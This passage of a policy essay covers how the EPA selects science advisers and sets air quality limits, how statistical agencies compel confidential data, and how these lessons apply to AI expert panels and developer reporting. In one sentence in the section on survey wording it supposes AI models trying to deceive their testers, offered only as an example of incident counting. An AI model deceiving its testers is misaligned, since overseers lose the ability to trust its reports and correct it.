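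Courts have enforced that duty. In 2006, the committee advised lowering the annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic meter to 13 or 14. The administrator kept it at 15, and in 2009 a federal appeals court sent the limit back because he hadn't explained his decision well enough. An administrator whose advisers agree with him is much safer from lawsuits. In Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a lawyer recalls having called agreement with the committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for a limit to survive in court. However, the same court upheld an ozone limit in 2013 that was weaker than the committee had recommended, so agreement isn't always necessary.

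Both bodies must also follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires a balance of viewpoints. Most of their members serve as temporary government employees, who must disclose their finances and give their own best judgment, unlike the "representatives" on some other committees, who speak for a group with a stake in the decision. Because these members aren't supposed to speak for any group, it's unclear what viewpoint each one adds to the balance, and administrators have used that uncertainty.

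### How the EPA arrived at 9 micrograms

Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometers across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. Most come from burning things. In 2012, the EPA set the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter, and in February 2024 it lowered this to 9.

EPA staff first reviewed the research and graded the evidence that particles cause each kind of harm. They gave the top grade, "causal", to the link between long-term exposure and early death. Nobody can run an experiment on this, so the evidence comes mainly from comparing death rates among people who breathe different amounts of particles, after adjusting for things like smoking and income.

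The staff then looked for limits that the evidence might support. Researchers hadn't found a concentration below which the harm stopped, so the staff couldn't take a safe level from the studies. Instead, they examined the average concentrations in places where researchers had linked particles to more deaths. The lowest such average in the main American studies was 9.3 micrograms per cubic meter.

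The advisory committee reviewed this work in 2022. All seven members thought 12 was too high. Most recommended 8 to 10, while a minority preferred 10 to 11.

Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, made the final choice. The Act leaves the size of its required safety margin to the administrator's judgment, and he picked 9.0, just below the lowest average in the American studies. EPA's *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Air Quality Health Standard* (2024) estimated that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion. Regan couldn't legally use the dollar figure to choose the limit because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards* notes, the administrator isn't allowed to consider cost.

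| Step | What the evidence showed | What somebody had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Grading the evidence | More deaths where people breathe more particles | How much proof of causation is enough |
| Finding possible limits | Harm in places averaging as little as 9.3 | Whether to go below the studied averages, and how far |
| Setting the limit | No sign of a safe level | How much risk may remain |

The members who wanted 8 and those who wanted 11 had read the same studies. Some may have trusted particular studies more, but much of the difference probably came from how cautious they thought the law should be. The committee was therefore doing some of the policy work that Jasanoff observed in successful advisory bodies. It published its ranges and its disagreement, so outsiders could see roughly where members were making policy judgments.

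Most committee members also wanted to cut the separate 24-hour limit from 35 micrograms to between 25 and 30, but Regan left it at 35.

### The bar on grant-holders

In October 2017, Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, barred anyone with a current EPA grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He exempted people from state, tribal and local governments. He said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in such grants over three years, and that they should choose between the grants and their committee seats. According to a New York Times report summarized by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2019), he also thought the science panels underrepresented parts of the country and the industries the EPA regulates.

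The argument about grants has some merit. A researcher whose laboratory depends on EPA grants may hesitate to criticize the agency. She also benefits if the agency thinks her subject is important, and as an adviser she may have to judge evidence that includes her own papers.

Critics replied that the agency funds much of the country's research on air pollution, so Pruitt was excluding many of the people who knew the most about it. Mikie Sherrill, then a member of Congress, complained that the policy kept out some researchers but let in people paid by industry (Government Executive, 2019).

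The critics had the better case. An EPA grant doesn't give its holder an obvious reason to prefer a limit of 8 over one of 12. If she wants to please the agency, her answer should depend on who is running it, and Pruitt would hardly have welcomed a call for stricter rules. A steel company's employee, by contrast, knows which answer would save her employer money. The worry about researchers judging their own papers is more serious, but a committee can deal with it by having members sit out discussions of their own studies.

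Three courts ruled against the EPA in 2020 over its policy of barring scientists with EPA grants from its advisory committees. In February, a federal judge in New York found that the agency had given no adequate reason for abandoning its long-standing view that grants didn't disqualify advisers. In March, an appeals court in Boston let another challenge go ahead, and in April one in Washington found the policy unlawful because the EPA hadn't explained the change. The agency then dropped the policy. None of these courts decided whether a grant creates a conflict of interest, so a later administrator could try to reinstate the policy with better reasons.

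### What the auditors found

The EPA's handbook tells career staff to interview candidates for advisory committees, then recommend in writing at least one first choice and one alternate for each point of view the committee needs, with reasons. The administrator makes the final choice. *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most committees had followed this procedure. But the EPA had no written recommendations for 20 people appointed to the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee in fiscal year 2018. Political managers had asked for briefings instead and chosen from the full list of nominees.

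The share of academics on the EPA's Science Advisory Board fell from 77 percent in January 2017 to 50 percent in March 2018. On another body, which advises on the agency's own research, it fell from 11 of 17 members to 3 of 15.

The EPA told GAO that the briefings had allowed fuller discussion than a form would, and that it had deliberately reduced the number of academics because 77 percent was too many from one group. Inside Climate News' *Trump's EPA Skipped Ethics Reviews for Several New Advisers, Government Watchdog Finds* quotes the EPA's formal response, which called the main finding "inaccurate and possibly misleading". Christopher Zarba, who ran the board's staff office until 2018, disagreed, telling BuzzFeed News in *Trump's EPA Picked Science Advisors By A Secret Process* that the old method had secured people with the right expertise for upcoming reviews.

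A briefing leaves no record for anyone to check later, though it may well be more useful to a busy administrator than a form. The EPA didn't give GAO the briefing documents that it said contained the staff's evaluations. Treating "academics" as one interest group is also odd, because a toxicologist and an economist at the same university may agree about very little, and neither has a power company's financial stake in regulation.

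GAO also reviewed 74 financial disclosure forms from advisers on eight committees. On 17 forms, no ethics official had signed to confirm that the adviser met the rules, and on 42, GAO could not tell whether anyone had reviewed the form on time. GAO didn't try to determine whether any adviser had a conflict of interest. The problem predated the Trump administration, as another federal office had found similar gaps in forms from 2015. At times in 2017, the EPA's central ethics office had fewer than three full-time staff, so it had little capacity for spot checks.

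### The panel that met without the EPA

The clean air committee's seven members can't cover toxicology, epidemiology, statistics, atmospheric chemistry and everything else that goes into an air quality limit. The EPA had therefore usually given the committee a larger panel of specialists for each pollutant. In October 2018, Andrew Wheeler, Pruitt's successor, disbanded the particle panel and dropped plans for an ozone panel. He wanted to finish both reviews by the end of 2020, and having fewer reviewers would speed up the process.

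The committee itself asked for the specialists back. In April 2019 its chair, Tony Cox, a risk consultant whom Pruitt had appointed, wrote to Wheeler that the members needed more expertise to review the particle evidence properly. Wheeler instead appointed a pool of consultants to answer the members' written questions. This saved time, but the consultants didn't debate the evidence with each other, as a panel would have.

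In October 2019, a year after their dismissal, about 20 of the former panelists held their own public meeting near Washington. Zarba helped run it, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, hosted it. The panelists worked from the EPA's draft documents and concluded unanimously that the annual limit should be between 8 and 10.

Two months later, the official committee split over whether to keep the limit at 12 or lower it. Cox had long argued that studies like those behind the limit show only that particles and deaths are correlated, not that cutting particles would prevent deaths. The EPA's staff thought the evidence gave good reason to doubt that 12 was strict enough. Wheeler kept the limit at 12 in December 2020, and the following June the Biden administration said it would reconsider, according to DieselNet's *US EPA finalizes stronger air quality standards for particulate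 matter* (2024).

The unofficial panel had no legal standing, so Wheeler didn't have to explain why he disagreed with it. In 2022, most of the official committee recommended the same range as the panel, 8 to 10. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Lianne Sheppard, the committee's new chair, had been on the unofficial panel.

### Whether new members changed the advice

GAO counted who served on the committees but didn't measure how membership affected their advice. A rough comparison is possible, though, because the clean air committee reviewed two pollutants twice within a few years, under different chairs.

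| Review | Committee under Cox, 2019–20 | Committee under Sheppard, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, annual limit of 12 | Split on whether to lower it | All for lowering it, most to between 8 and 10 |
| Ozone, limit of 70 parts per billion | Most for keeping it | All but one for lowering it, to between 55 and 60 |

Ozone is a better comparison than particles, because EPA staff had added newer studies for the second particle review. The second ozone review relied mainly on the scientific assessment the EPA had finished in 2020, and the agency's staff supported a standard of 70 parts per billion both times. But five of the seven committee members had changed, and the committee's advice moved by at least 10 parts per billion. Membership seems to have mattered a lot, at least where the evidence left room for judgment.

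Two pollutants and two committees are a small sample, and advisers don't always give the person who appointed them the advice he wants. Cox's committee asked Wheeler for specialists he had just dismissed. The committee that criticized the administrator in 2006 served under the same president he did. When Regan's own appointees called for a much stricter ozone limit in 2023, he started a new review instead of adopting it, which put the decision off for years.

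### Two clean sweeps

In March 2021, Regan dismissed every member of both bodies. He cited the grant policy, the loss of the specialist panels and the appointment process that GAO had criticized. Those were good reasons to fix the process, but weaker reasons to remove everyone appointed through it. The EPA (2020) had given Cox and James Boylan, a Georgia air pollution official, new three-year terms from October 2020, and Regan ended those terms after six months.

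Regan then reappointed Boylan and Mark Frampton, a lung specialist, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. Cox, whom critics had accused of taking research money from an oil lobbying group, didn't return. The National Association of Scholars, a conservative group with ties to Cox (not the National Academy of Sciences), thinks Regan broke an important norm. Its *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* describes his dismissal of another adviser, the statistician Stanley Young, as "of little precedent and dubious legality".

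In January 2025, members of both bodies learned by email that the new administration was following precedent and "resetting" them (Michigan Public, 2025). Some members of the clean air committee had joined only the previous autumn. The EPA said it wanted to reverse their politicization under Biden, much as Regan had said he was repairing the damage from Trump's first term.

The clean air committee then had no members for more than 13 months, and the board had none for more than 14. During that time, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the particle limit of 9 micrograms per cubic meter.

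Lee Zeldin, the current administrator, filled the clean air committee in March 2026. Cox is chair again and Young is a member. The others are two state regulators, from Texas and Indiana, employees of the steelmaker Nucor and the carbon manufacturer Orion, and a doctor in private practice (EPA, *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory*, 2026). Zeldin reasonably argues that a second state regulator gives a stronger voice to the people who carry out the limits. But he chose no academic researchers, who usually hold most of the seats, although many were nominated (Reilly and Guillén, *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*, 2026).

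The doctor is an ophthalmologist, and he qualifies because the law requires only that the seat go to a physician. For 50 years, though, it had gone to lung and heart specialists and others who had studied the effects of air pollution, according to a New York Times report summarized by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2026).

The new Science Advisory Board is much more conventional. Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026) counts 21 academics among its 37 members, or 57 percent, a higher share than in 2018. Five members work for industry, two of them at the chemical company Chemours. Zeldin changed the clean air committee far more, the body whose agreement helps most in court. The Foley Hoag lawyer suggests that judges may defer less to the committee's recommendations after so many overhauls. If so, administrators' efforts to control the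 committee would make its support of little use in court.

### Which selection rules would have helped

The EPA's written rules didn't stop any of this. Each of them left the administrator a way around it.

*EPN Comments on SAB Nominations FY2026* (Environmental Protection Network, 2025) notes that the law requires every member of the EPA's Science Advisory Board to be qualified to evaluate the evidence. This requirement excludes plainly unqualified people, but thousands of others can meet it. A narrower rule, such as requiring a physician who has published research on air pollution, would exclude more candidates.

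Agencies can easily invoke the requirement that advisory committees be balanced, as Pruitt's EPA did when it cut the number of academics on them. The requirement is hard to enforce because courts either refuse to rule on balance or defer heavily to the agency, according to a legal analysis that GAO cites.

Advisers file their financial disclosure forms confidentially, so outsiders have to trust an ethics office that may not have read them. Publishing the relevant parts would let journalists and rival experts do some of the checking, though it might also deter a few candidates who want to keep their holdings private.

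**Fixed terms.** A three-year term didn't protect Cox or Boylan, because the administrator could end it at any time. Congress could allow dismissal only for misconduct or failure to do the work, and stagger the terms so that one administrator can't replace everyone at once. These protections would also make a bad appointee harder to remove.

Outside bodies can nominate expert advisers, as they already do for the EPA's scientific panel on pesticides. The EPA administrator must choose the panel's seven permanent members from names that the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation put forward. This leaves the administrator a choice among candidates whose scientific standing someone else has checked. Both nominating bodies, like the EPA, answer to the president, so a private academy would be more independent. But academies tend to pick people like their own members, who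 may know little about running a power plant or a state agency.

Outside nomination and protected terms would have helped the clean air committee most. They work best together, because careful nomination achieves little if the next administrator can dismiss the adviser at will.

### Three expert panels on AI

Governments have recently set up several bodies to advise them on AI. Their rules differ from the EPA's, and from each other's.

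| | EU AI Act's scientific panel | UN scientific panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The European Commission | The secretary-general proposes and the General Assembly appoints | The British government chose the chair, and governments nominate an advisory panel |
| Size | Up to 60 | 40 | More than 100 contributors |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Three years | None set in law |
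| Limits on members | Independent of AI developers, with public declarations of interests | No more than two from one country or one organization, and they must disclose conflicts | None set in law |
| Main power | Warn the AI Office about a dangerous model | Publish an annual report that doesn't prescribe policy | Publish a report that doesn't recommend policy |

The EU panel resembles the clean air committee most closely. If its members think a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which may lead the Commission to demand documents or test the model. This gives the panel influence, so companies and governments have a reason to care who sits on it. But the Commission, which would have to act on an alert, also chooses the members and decides every two years whether to keep them. An expert who wants another term might hesitate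 to send an alert that would embarrass the Commission, for example during trade talks with the United States. Longer terms that can't be renewed would be a simple way to remove that worry.

The panel's declarations of interests are public, which is better than the EPA's confidential forms. Like Pruitt's rule, the panel's rule on independence from developers excludes many people with relevant expertise, because much of the knowledge about training the most capable models is inside a few companies. The panel's rule is easier to defend, because a company's employees stand to gain or lose from decisions about its models, and the panel can still question them as witnesses. It will be harder to decide what to do about professors who depend on a company for research money or free computing. The Commission may lose a good part of the field if it excludes all of them, but if it admits them, it should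 at least keep them out of decisions about that company's models.

The UN panel has the best protection against mass dismissal. The General Assembly appointed the panel's first 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and can ignore the panel, but it can't dismiss the members. Each country can have at most two members, so the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, can hold at most four seats between them. Governments elsewhere will probably consider the panel fairer as a result, but it may have too few people who have worked on the largest models. Unless it sets up working groups, it will also lack specialist subpanels like those Wheeler disbanded.

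The International AI Safety Report depends much more on one person. After the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. About 30 governments, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated advisers who comment on drafts. Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, so a government can't block a sentence it dislikes, as it might if every line needed unanimous approval. But the report's staff work inside the UK AI Security Institute, and no law requires anyone to produce another edition, whereas the Clean Air Act obliged Zeldin to fill his committee again.

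## Collecting data under a legal duty

Expert advisers can judge only the evidence they have, and much of the evidence about AI is inside companies that would rather keep it private. Statistical agencies often face the same reluctance. They can legally require firms to answer, and in return they promise that nobody will use a firm's answers against it. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has collected figures from oil companies since 1977, but its rushed attempt to survey cryptocurrency miners failed badly.

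### Why Congress wanted its own oil figures

During the oil embargo of 1973–74, many people suspected that oil companies were holding back supplies to raise prices. Congress couldn't easily check, because the government got many of its figures from the companies and their trade association. In 1974, Congress gave the new Federal Energy Administration the power to demand data. But that agency also promoted the president's energy policy, so critics distrusted its numbers too.

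When Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977, it put the department's statisticians in a separate unit, the Energy Information Administration (EIA). The head of the EIA doesn't need permission from anyone else in the department to collect or analyze data, and no other federal official has to approve the substance of the EIA's technical reports before it publishes them. An energy secretary can dispute a forecast but has no legal power to block its publication.

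This independence has limits. The president appoints the agency's head and could try to dismiss him, as President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must also approve each new survey form.

EIA's power to demand answers, which dates from 1974, covers major energy consumers as well as suppliers. In a correction to one of its forms, EIA listed the sanctions for refusing as a civil penalty of up to $12,937 a day for each violation and a court order to comply. At the maximum rate, a single violation lasting a year would cost a company about $4.7 million. That would hurt a small fuel distributor, but a company that spends billions on data centers would worry more about the court order.

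The companies still supply the numbers, so a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee they're accurate. But it lets the agency ask every company the same question about the same period and compare the answers. If a refiner reports receiving much less oil than pipeline companies report delivering to it, the refiner or the pipeline companies have to explain the difference.

### A promise not to tell the regulator

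A national total poses little risk to a refiner, but the refiner may be badly hurt if competitors or antitrust lawyers see its own figures. Statisticians deal with this through functional separation, the rule that nobody may use data collected for statistics against the person or firm that supplied them.

Promises to keep reported data confidential have failed before. In 1961, the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission obtain a paper company's copies of its reports to the Census Bureau. The law protected only the bureau's copies, so Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the following year. In 1991, the Justice Department concluded that its antitrust investigators could get company reports from the Energy Information Administration.

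A 2002 law, which Congress reenacted in 2018 as the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, greatly strengthened the promise. An agency that collects data under the law's pledge of confidentiality may not give identifiable answers to a regulator or prosecutor without the respondent's consent. An official who knowingly does so commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The law applies only where the agency has made the pledge. On Form 861, for example, electric utilities report their sales and customers, and the EIA publishes most of the answers utility by utility.

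The confidentiality pledge should make answers more honest because it removes most of the reward for lying. Suppose a data center draws far more power than its owner told the local authorities. If the authorities will see the survey, the owner could lose a permit by answering truthfully. If only statisticians will see it, the owner gains very little by lying and still risks penalties. The argument is weaker when a company fears the published total, perhaps because a high one could lead to a new tax on the whole industry, or when it doubts the pledge will last.

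A recent survey in Texas offers some evidence of what companies will disclose. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 400 data center projects over 250 questions, including ones about electricity, water and tax breaks. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 percent responded while ERCOT was promising to keep individual answers confidential. ERCOT then asked for permission to publish some of them, and by 3 December only six projects had indicated they would agree. Some companies were worried about revealing their projects' exact locations, so ERCOT offered to publish only the county.

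The governor had ordered the audit, so confidentiality probably wasn't the only reason so many companies responded. A high response rate also doesn't show that the answers were accurate. But the large gap between a 95 percent response rate and six projects suggests that a purely voluntary public register would be nearly empty.

### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

Cryptocurrency miners run thousands of computers that compete to add transactions to a shared ledger. In 2024, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) could only roughly estimate miners' electricity use, at 0.6 to 2.3 percent of the US total, according to Utility Dive.

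Before an agency can use a new form, it normally has to invite public comments and then get OMB's approval, which takes months. It can skip the wait if its head determines that the delay is reasonably likely to cause public harm. The EIA's head, Joseph DeCarolis, claimed this exception on 24 January 2024. In his letter to OMB, EIA's *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* (2024), he noted that the price of Bitcoin had risen about 50 percent in three months, which encourages mining, and that a cold snap was straining electricity supplies. But he admitted that the agency could not "quantitatively assess the likelihood of public harm", and gave this as a reason for urgency.

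OMB approved the survey two days later, and the survey required 82 companies to report every month until July. The form asked for each site's coordinates, its electricity consumption and the names of its main energy suppliers, according to The Energy Mag's *What the US Wants to Know Exactly in the Bitcoin Mining Survey* (2024). EIA estimated that each response would take half an hour. On 9 February, while companies were already required to fill in the form, EIA (2024) invited comments on it and proposed continuing the survey for another three years with the same time estimate.

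The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a Bitcoin miner, sued on 22 February, the day before the first deadline. The agency offered not to enforce the survey for a month, but the judge didn't think this was enough. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) stopped the survey the next day. The judge thought the facts behind the supposed emergency probably fell far short of what the law required. The plaintiffs reported that they had already spent more than 40 hours on the survey, and he called the half-hour estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading".

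The EIA had asked for emergency approval of the survey to save time, but it withdrew the survey on 26 February. In the *Notice of Agreement* (2024), filed four days later and 37 days after the emergency request, the government promised to destroy all the data it had received and to put any future survey of miners through public comment. It also paid the plaintiffs $2,199.45 for their legal costs.

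The companies won on procedure. The judge didn't rule that the EIA lacked the power to make miners answer, and the settlement left the parties free to dispute that later. The agency had a reasonable question and a law to support it, but its case for an emergency was weak and it had badly underestimated the work. At 40 hours each, the 82 companies would have needed a total of 3,280 hours for their first reports, instead of the 41 the EIA had assumed.

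### A slower attempt with data centers

Later in 2024, the agency announced that it would try again to survey the miners, this time with public comment, according to Earthjustice's *U.S. Energy Information Administration to Advance New Survey*. It was more cautious with data centers. In March 2026, it announced voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centers (EIA, 2026). Its new head, Tristan Abbey, called the pilots "a data exploration exercise" in Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*.

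Abbey wrote to Senator Elizabeth Warren that the agency would use the pilots to learn which questions companies could answer well, and that no company would have to answer all of them (EIA, 2026). After a second round of pilots in at least three more states, the agency would develop a mandatory survey.

On 27 November 2026, the EIA proposed an annual national survey of all data centers designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses and 12,200 hours of work, or about 8.7 hours per response. That is 17 times its estimate for the crypto form, which suggests it learned from the lawsuit. The agency would publish only combined figures, under the 2018 confidentiality law. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the agency wants to run the survey that year. The notice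 doesn't specify whether companies would have to respond, although Abbey had described the eventual survey as mandatory.

Measurements would replace a lot of guesswork about AI's energy use, but they wouldn't settle every argument about it. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), which calls for mandatory reporting, notes that estimates of the energy needed for one language model query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. A building's electricity bill can't show which estimate is right, because the same building may train models, answer queries and store people's photographs.

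Another approach is to ask the utilities. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that a broad energy bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would require new reporting on data center load. The EIA would have to add data centers to Form 861, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The report also claims that Congress passed the bill on 1 December, but it is secondhand and may mean only that one chamber did. A utility has less reason than a data center to understate the center's electricity use, so these figures would be a useful check on the others.

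### What a collection on AI could cover

A statistical agency could collect four kinds of information from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models:

- How many AI chips each company owns or rents, where they are, and how much of their time goes to training, research and serving customers.
- When each large training run started and ended, and how many operations it took.
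- How many people and businesses use each model, and how often it acts on its own, including inside the company that built it.
- What went wrong, how serious it was, and how much use the model was getting at the time. Ten incidents in a million tasks are much more worrying than ten in a billion.

The number of operations in a training run is fairly easy to define. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice it achieves 40 percent of that:

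100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the run will use about 300 gigawatt-hours. Someone who knew the electricity consumption could check whether the developer's figure for the number of operations was plausible. The check is rough, because a developer could claim that its chips had achieved only 20 percent utilization and so halve the number of operations it reports without changing the electricity consumption.

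The US government briefly required reports like these. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, their safety test results and how they protected the finished models. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress hasn't replaced it.

The EU currently imposes the broadest duties on developers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ operations. It must also keep technical documentation, including the computing power and energy used in training, and give it to the AI Office on request. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers their laws cover. California also requires large developers to regularly summarize the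 catastrophic risks of using their own models internally.

The three laws all require reports of serious incidents:

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
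| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These regulatory duties lack functional separation. The AI Office can use a developer's answers in deciding whether to fine it, and California's attorney general can sue. The EU and California both limit what officials may publish, which helps keep a company's information from its competitors but doesn't stop the government from acting against the company.

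### Why five companies are too few

California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents that developers report, without identifying the developers. Keeping them anonymous will be difficult because there are only four or five frontier developers and journalists follow all of them.

Statistical agencies have standard rules for this. One common rule requires at least three respondents behind any published number. Another protects the largest firm from the second largest, which can subtract its own figure from the total and guess that the remainder belongs mostly to its rival. Call the largest firm's figure x₁, the second largest x₂ and the total T. The agency must withhold the total if:

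T − x₁ − x₂ < p × x₁

The left side is the smaller firms' combined contribution. If it is less than the chosen fraction p of the largest firm's figure, the second firm's guess at that figure will be too close. Agencies often keep p secret, but 15 percent is a plausible value.

Here is how five imaginary developers might divide 100 units of computing:

| Use | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Error in B's estimate of A |
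|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 24 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 41 | 12.5% |
| Internal research | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 10% |
| Serving customers | 16 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 45 | 100% |
| All uses | 50 | 30 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 100 | 40% |

If the agency published the training total of 41, B would subtract its own 14 and conclude that A had used at most 27. A's true figure is 24, so B's estimate would be only 12.5 percent too high. The agency therefore has to withhold both this total and the internal research total.

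The customer total passes the test by itself, but the agency can't publish it alongside the overall total. Anyone could subtract 45 from 100 and learn that training and research together came to 55. B could then subtract its own 17 and estimate A's share at 38. That estimate is also within 15 percent of the true figure, 34, so the agency has to withhold the customer total too. Of the four totals, it can publish only the overall one, although a policymaker would most want the other three.

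The problem arises partly because A and B are so large. Totals for five companies of equal size could all be published under this rule. But AI developers differ in size, and any further breakdown, such as by country or type of chip, makes the cells smaller. Incident data is even harder to publish, because a rare kind of accident may have happened at only one company.

An agency could publish wide ranges instead of exact numbers, wait several years, or ask the companies for consent, though judging by Texas, few would give it. It could also decide not to apply the rules that protect individual companies' figures. The EIA states on some of its oil forms that it doesn't apply them, so a published number may come mostly from one or two companies. Congress could authorize the same for AI computing. Developers would then know beforehand that their rivals might work out their figures, and some would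 answer less candidly.

### When the question changes

A statistic is also less useful if officials can't compare it with last year's. The Census Bureau learned how sensitive such comparisons are to a question's wording from a survey it sends to American businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". The bureau then broadened the question to cover AI in any business function.

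A bakery owner who uses a chatbot to write job advertisements but makes bread as before could correctly have answered no in October and yes in December without changing anything. The reported share of businesses using AI jumped from about 10 percent to about 17 percent. It had been rising by around a percentage point every few months, so most of the jump must have come from the change in wording.

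The new question is probably better, since many businesses use AI mainly for office work, but it wasn't asked in 2024. Joining the old and new series will make AI use appear to jump suddenly, while keeping them separate leaves only a very short new series.

An agency that rewords a survey question can keep its results roughly comparable over time by asking a random half of its respondents the old question and the other half the new one for a few months. If the old wording gives 10 percent and the new one 17 percent in the same weeks, the difference is due to the wording, apart from sampling error. The agency can then adjust older figures, though only roughly, because the effect of the wording may have been smaller when fewer offices used chatbots.

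AI incident reports will need this even more. If a regulator starts counting attempts by a model to deceive its testers, reported incidents may double even in a year when models became safer. The regulator should keep publishing the old count alongside the new one until it has a few years of both.

### Statistics or enforcement

In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a pledge to provide or pay for the new power their data centers need. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley then sent a letter asking the Energy Information Administration (EIA) for a mandatory survey, partly to check that the companies were keeping the pledge (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In a later statement, Warren's office said the data was necessary to hold companies accountable (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

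The agency's proposed survey can't do this for any particular company. Its statisticians might see that a signatory was breaking the pledge, but the confidentiality law would make it a crime for them to tell the senators which one. They could publish a national total, which would show whether data centers as a group were using more power than expected.

Congress could instead require reports that regulators can act on. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a House bill that would require owners of AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental effects to the EPA every year. The EPA would publish the reports, apart from confidential commercial information, and could penalize an owner whose report was six months late. The bill counts connected buildings together, so an owner couldn't avoid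 reporting by splitting up a large site. But owners could still build just under 50 megawatts, and those who had to report would have good reason to make their figures look better.

The temptation is worse with AI incidents because the developer is often the only one who knows about them. A developer that may be fined over the incidents it discovers has a reason not to look hard for them. Confidentiality would reduce that temptation, but then an official who learned of a dangerous failure couldn't use the report to stop it.

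A government could run both systems. Developers would report serious incidents to a regulator by name and answer a separate, confidential survey about everything that went wrong. If the regulator had received 60 reports and the survey found 90 incidents of the same kind, the regulator would know that a third were missing, but not which developers had hidden them. If there were only five developers, it could inspect them all. But a developer that expected this comparison would report the same low number to both offices, and the statisticians might have to withhold the survey total to protect confidentiality.

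Confidential surveys are therefore best for facts that companies have little reason to hide from a statistician, such as how many chips they run or how many customers they serve. Enforcement needs evidence that the company doesn't control, such as independent tests of power plants' emission monitors. For AI, a regulator could require records from electricity suppliers, chip sellers and cloud companies. These records would help it catch an unreported training run but would reveal very little about what a model did once people started using it.

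## Using industry's money and confidential data

AI companies can spend far more studying their models than a government testing body can, so a regulator who needs the industry's data may need its money too. The EPA and vehicle makers have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute since 1980. In 2000, the institute published a check of confidential health records that air pollution regulators had relied on.

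### How the institute is built

In 1977, Congress told the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and made manufacturers prove that their products posed no such threat. According to Guston and colleagues, this put a heavy burden on manufacturers without giving the EPA more reason to trust their research. Charles Powers, then an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, persuaded the agency and the manufacturers to pay for an independent institute instead.

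Each side contributed about $3 million a year. By 2000, 28 companies shared the industry's half, an average of about $107,000 each, so no single manufacturer could do much damage by leaving.

The funders have to agree on the institute's board, but the board appoints the scientific committees without their approval. The board's first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, who was unlikely to take orders from carmakers or government officials.

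At the Health Effects Institute, one committee asks the funders what they need to know, then chooses researchers by open competition. Its members have an interest in thinking that their projects went well, so a separate committee reviews the finished work and publishes a commentary alongside it. The institute publishes all results, including negative ones, so a funder cannot suppress a study it dislikes.

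The institute also makes no policy recommendations. It might report that diesel exhaust damages the lungs, but it wouldn't propose a limit. A manufacturer can therefore accept a finding and still oppose the rule the EPA bases on it.

### Why industry wanted the Harvard data

In 1993, researchers at Harvard published the Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A second study, published in 1995, used American Cancer Society records on 552,138 adults and found a difference of 17 percent.

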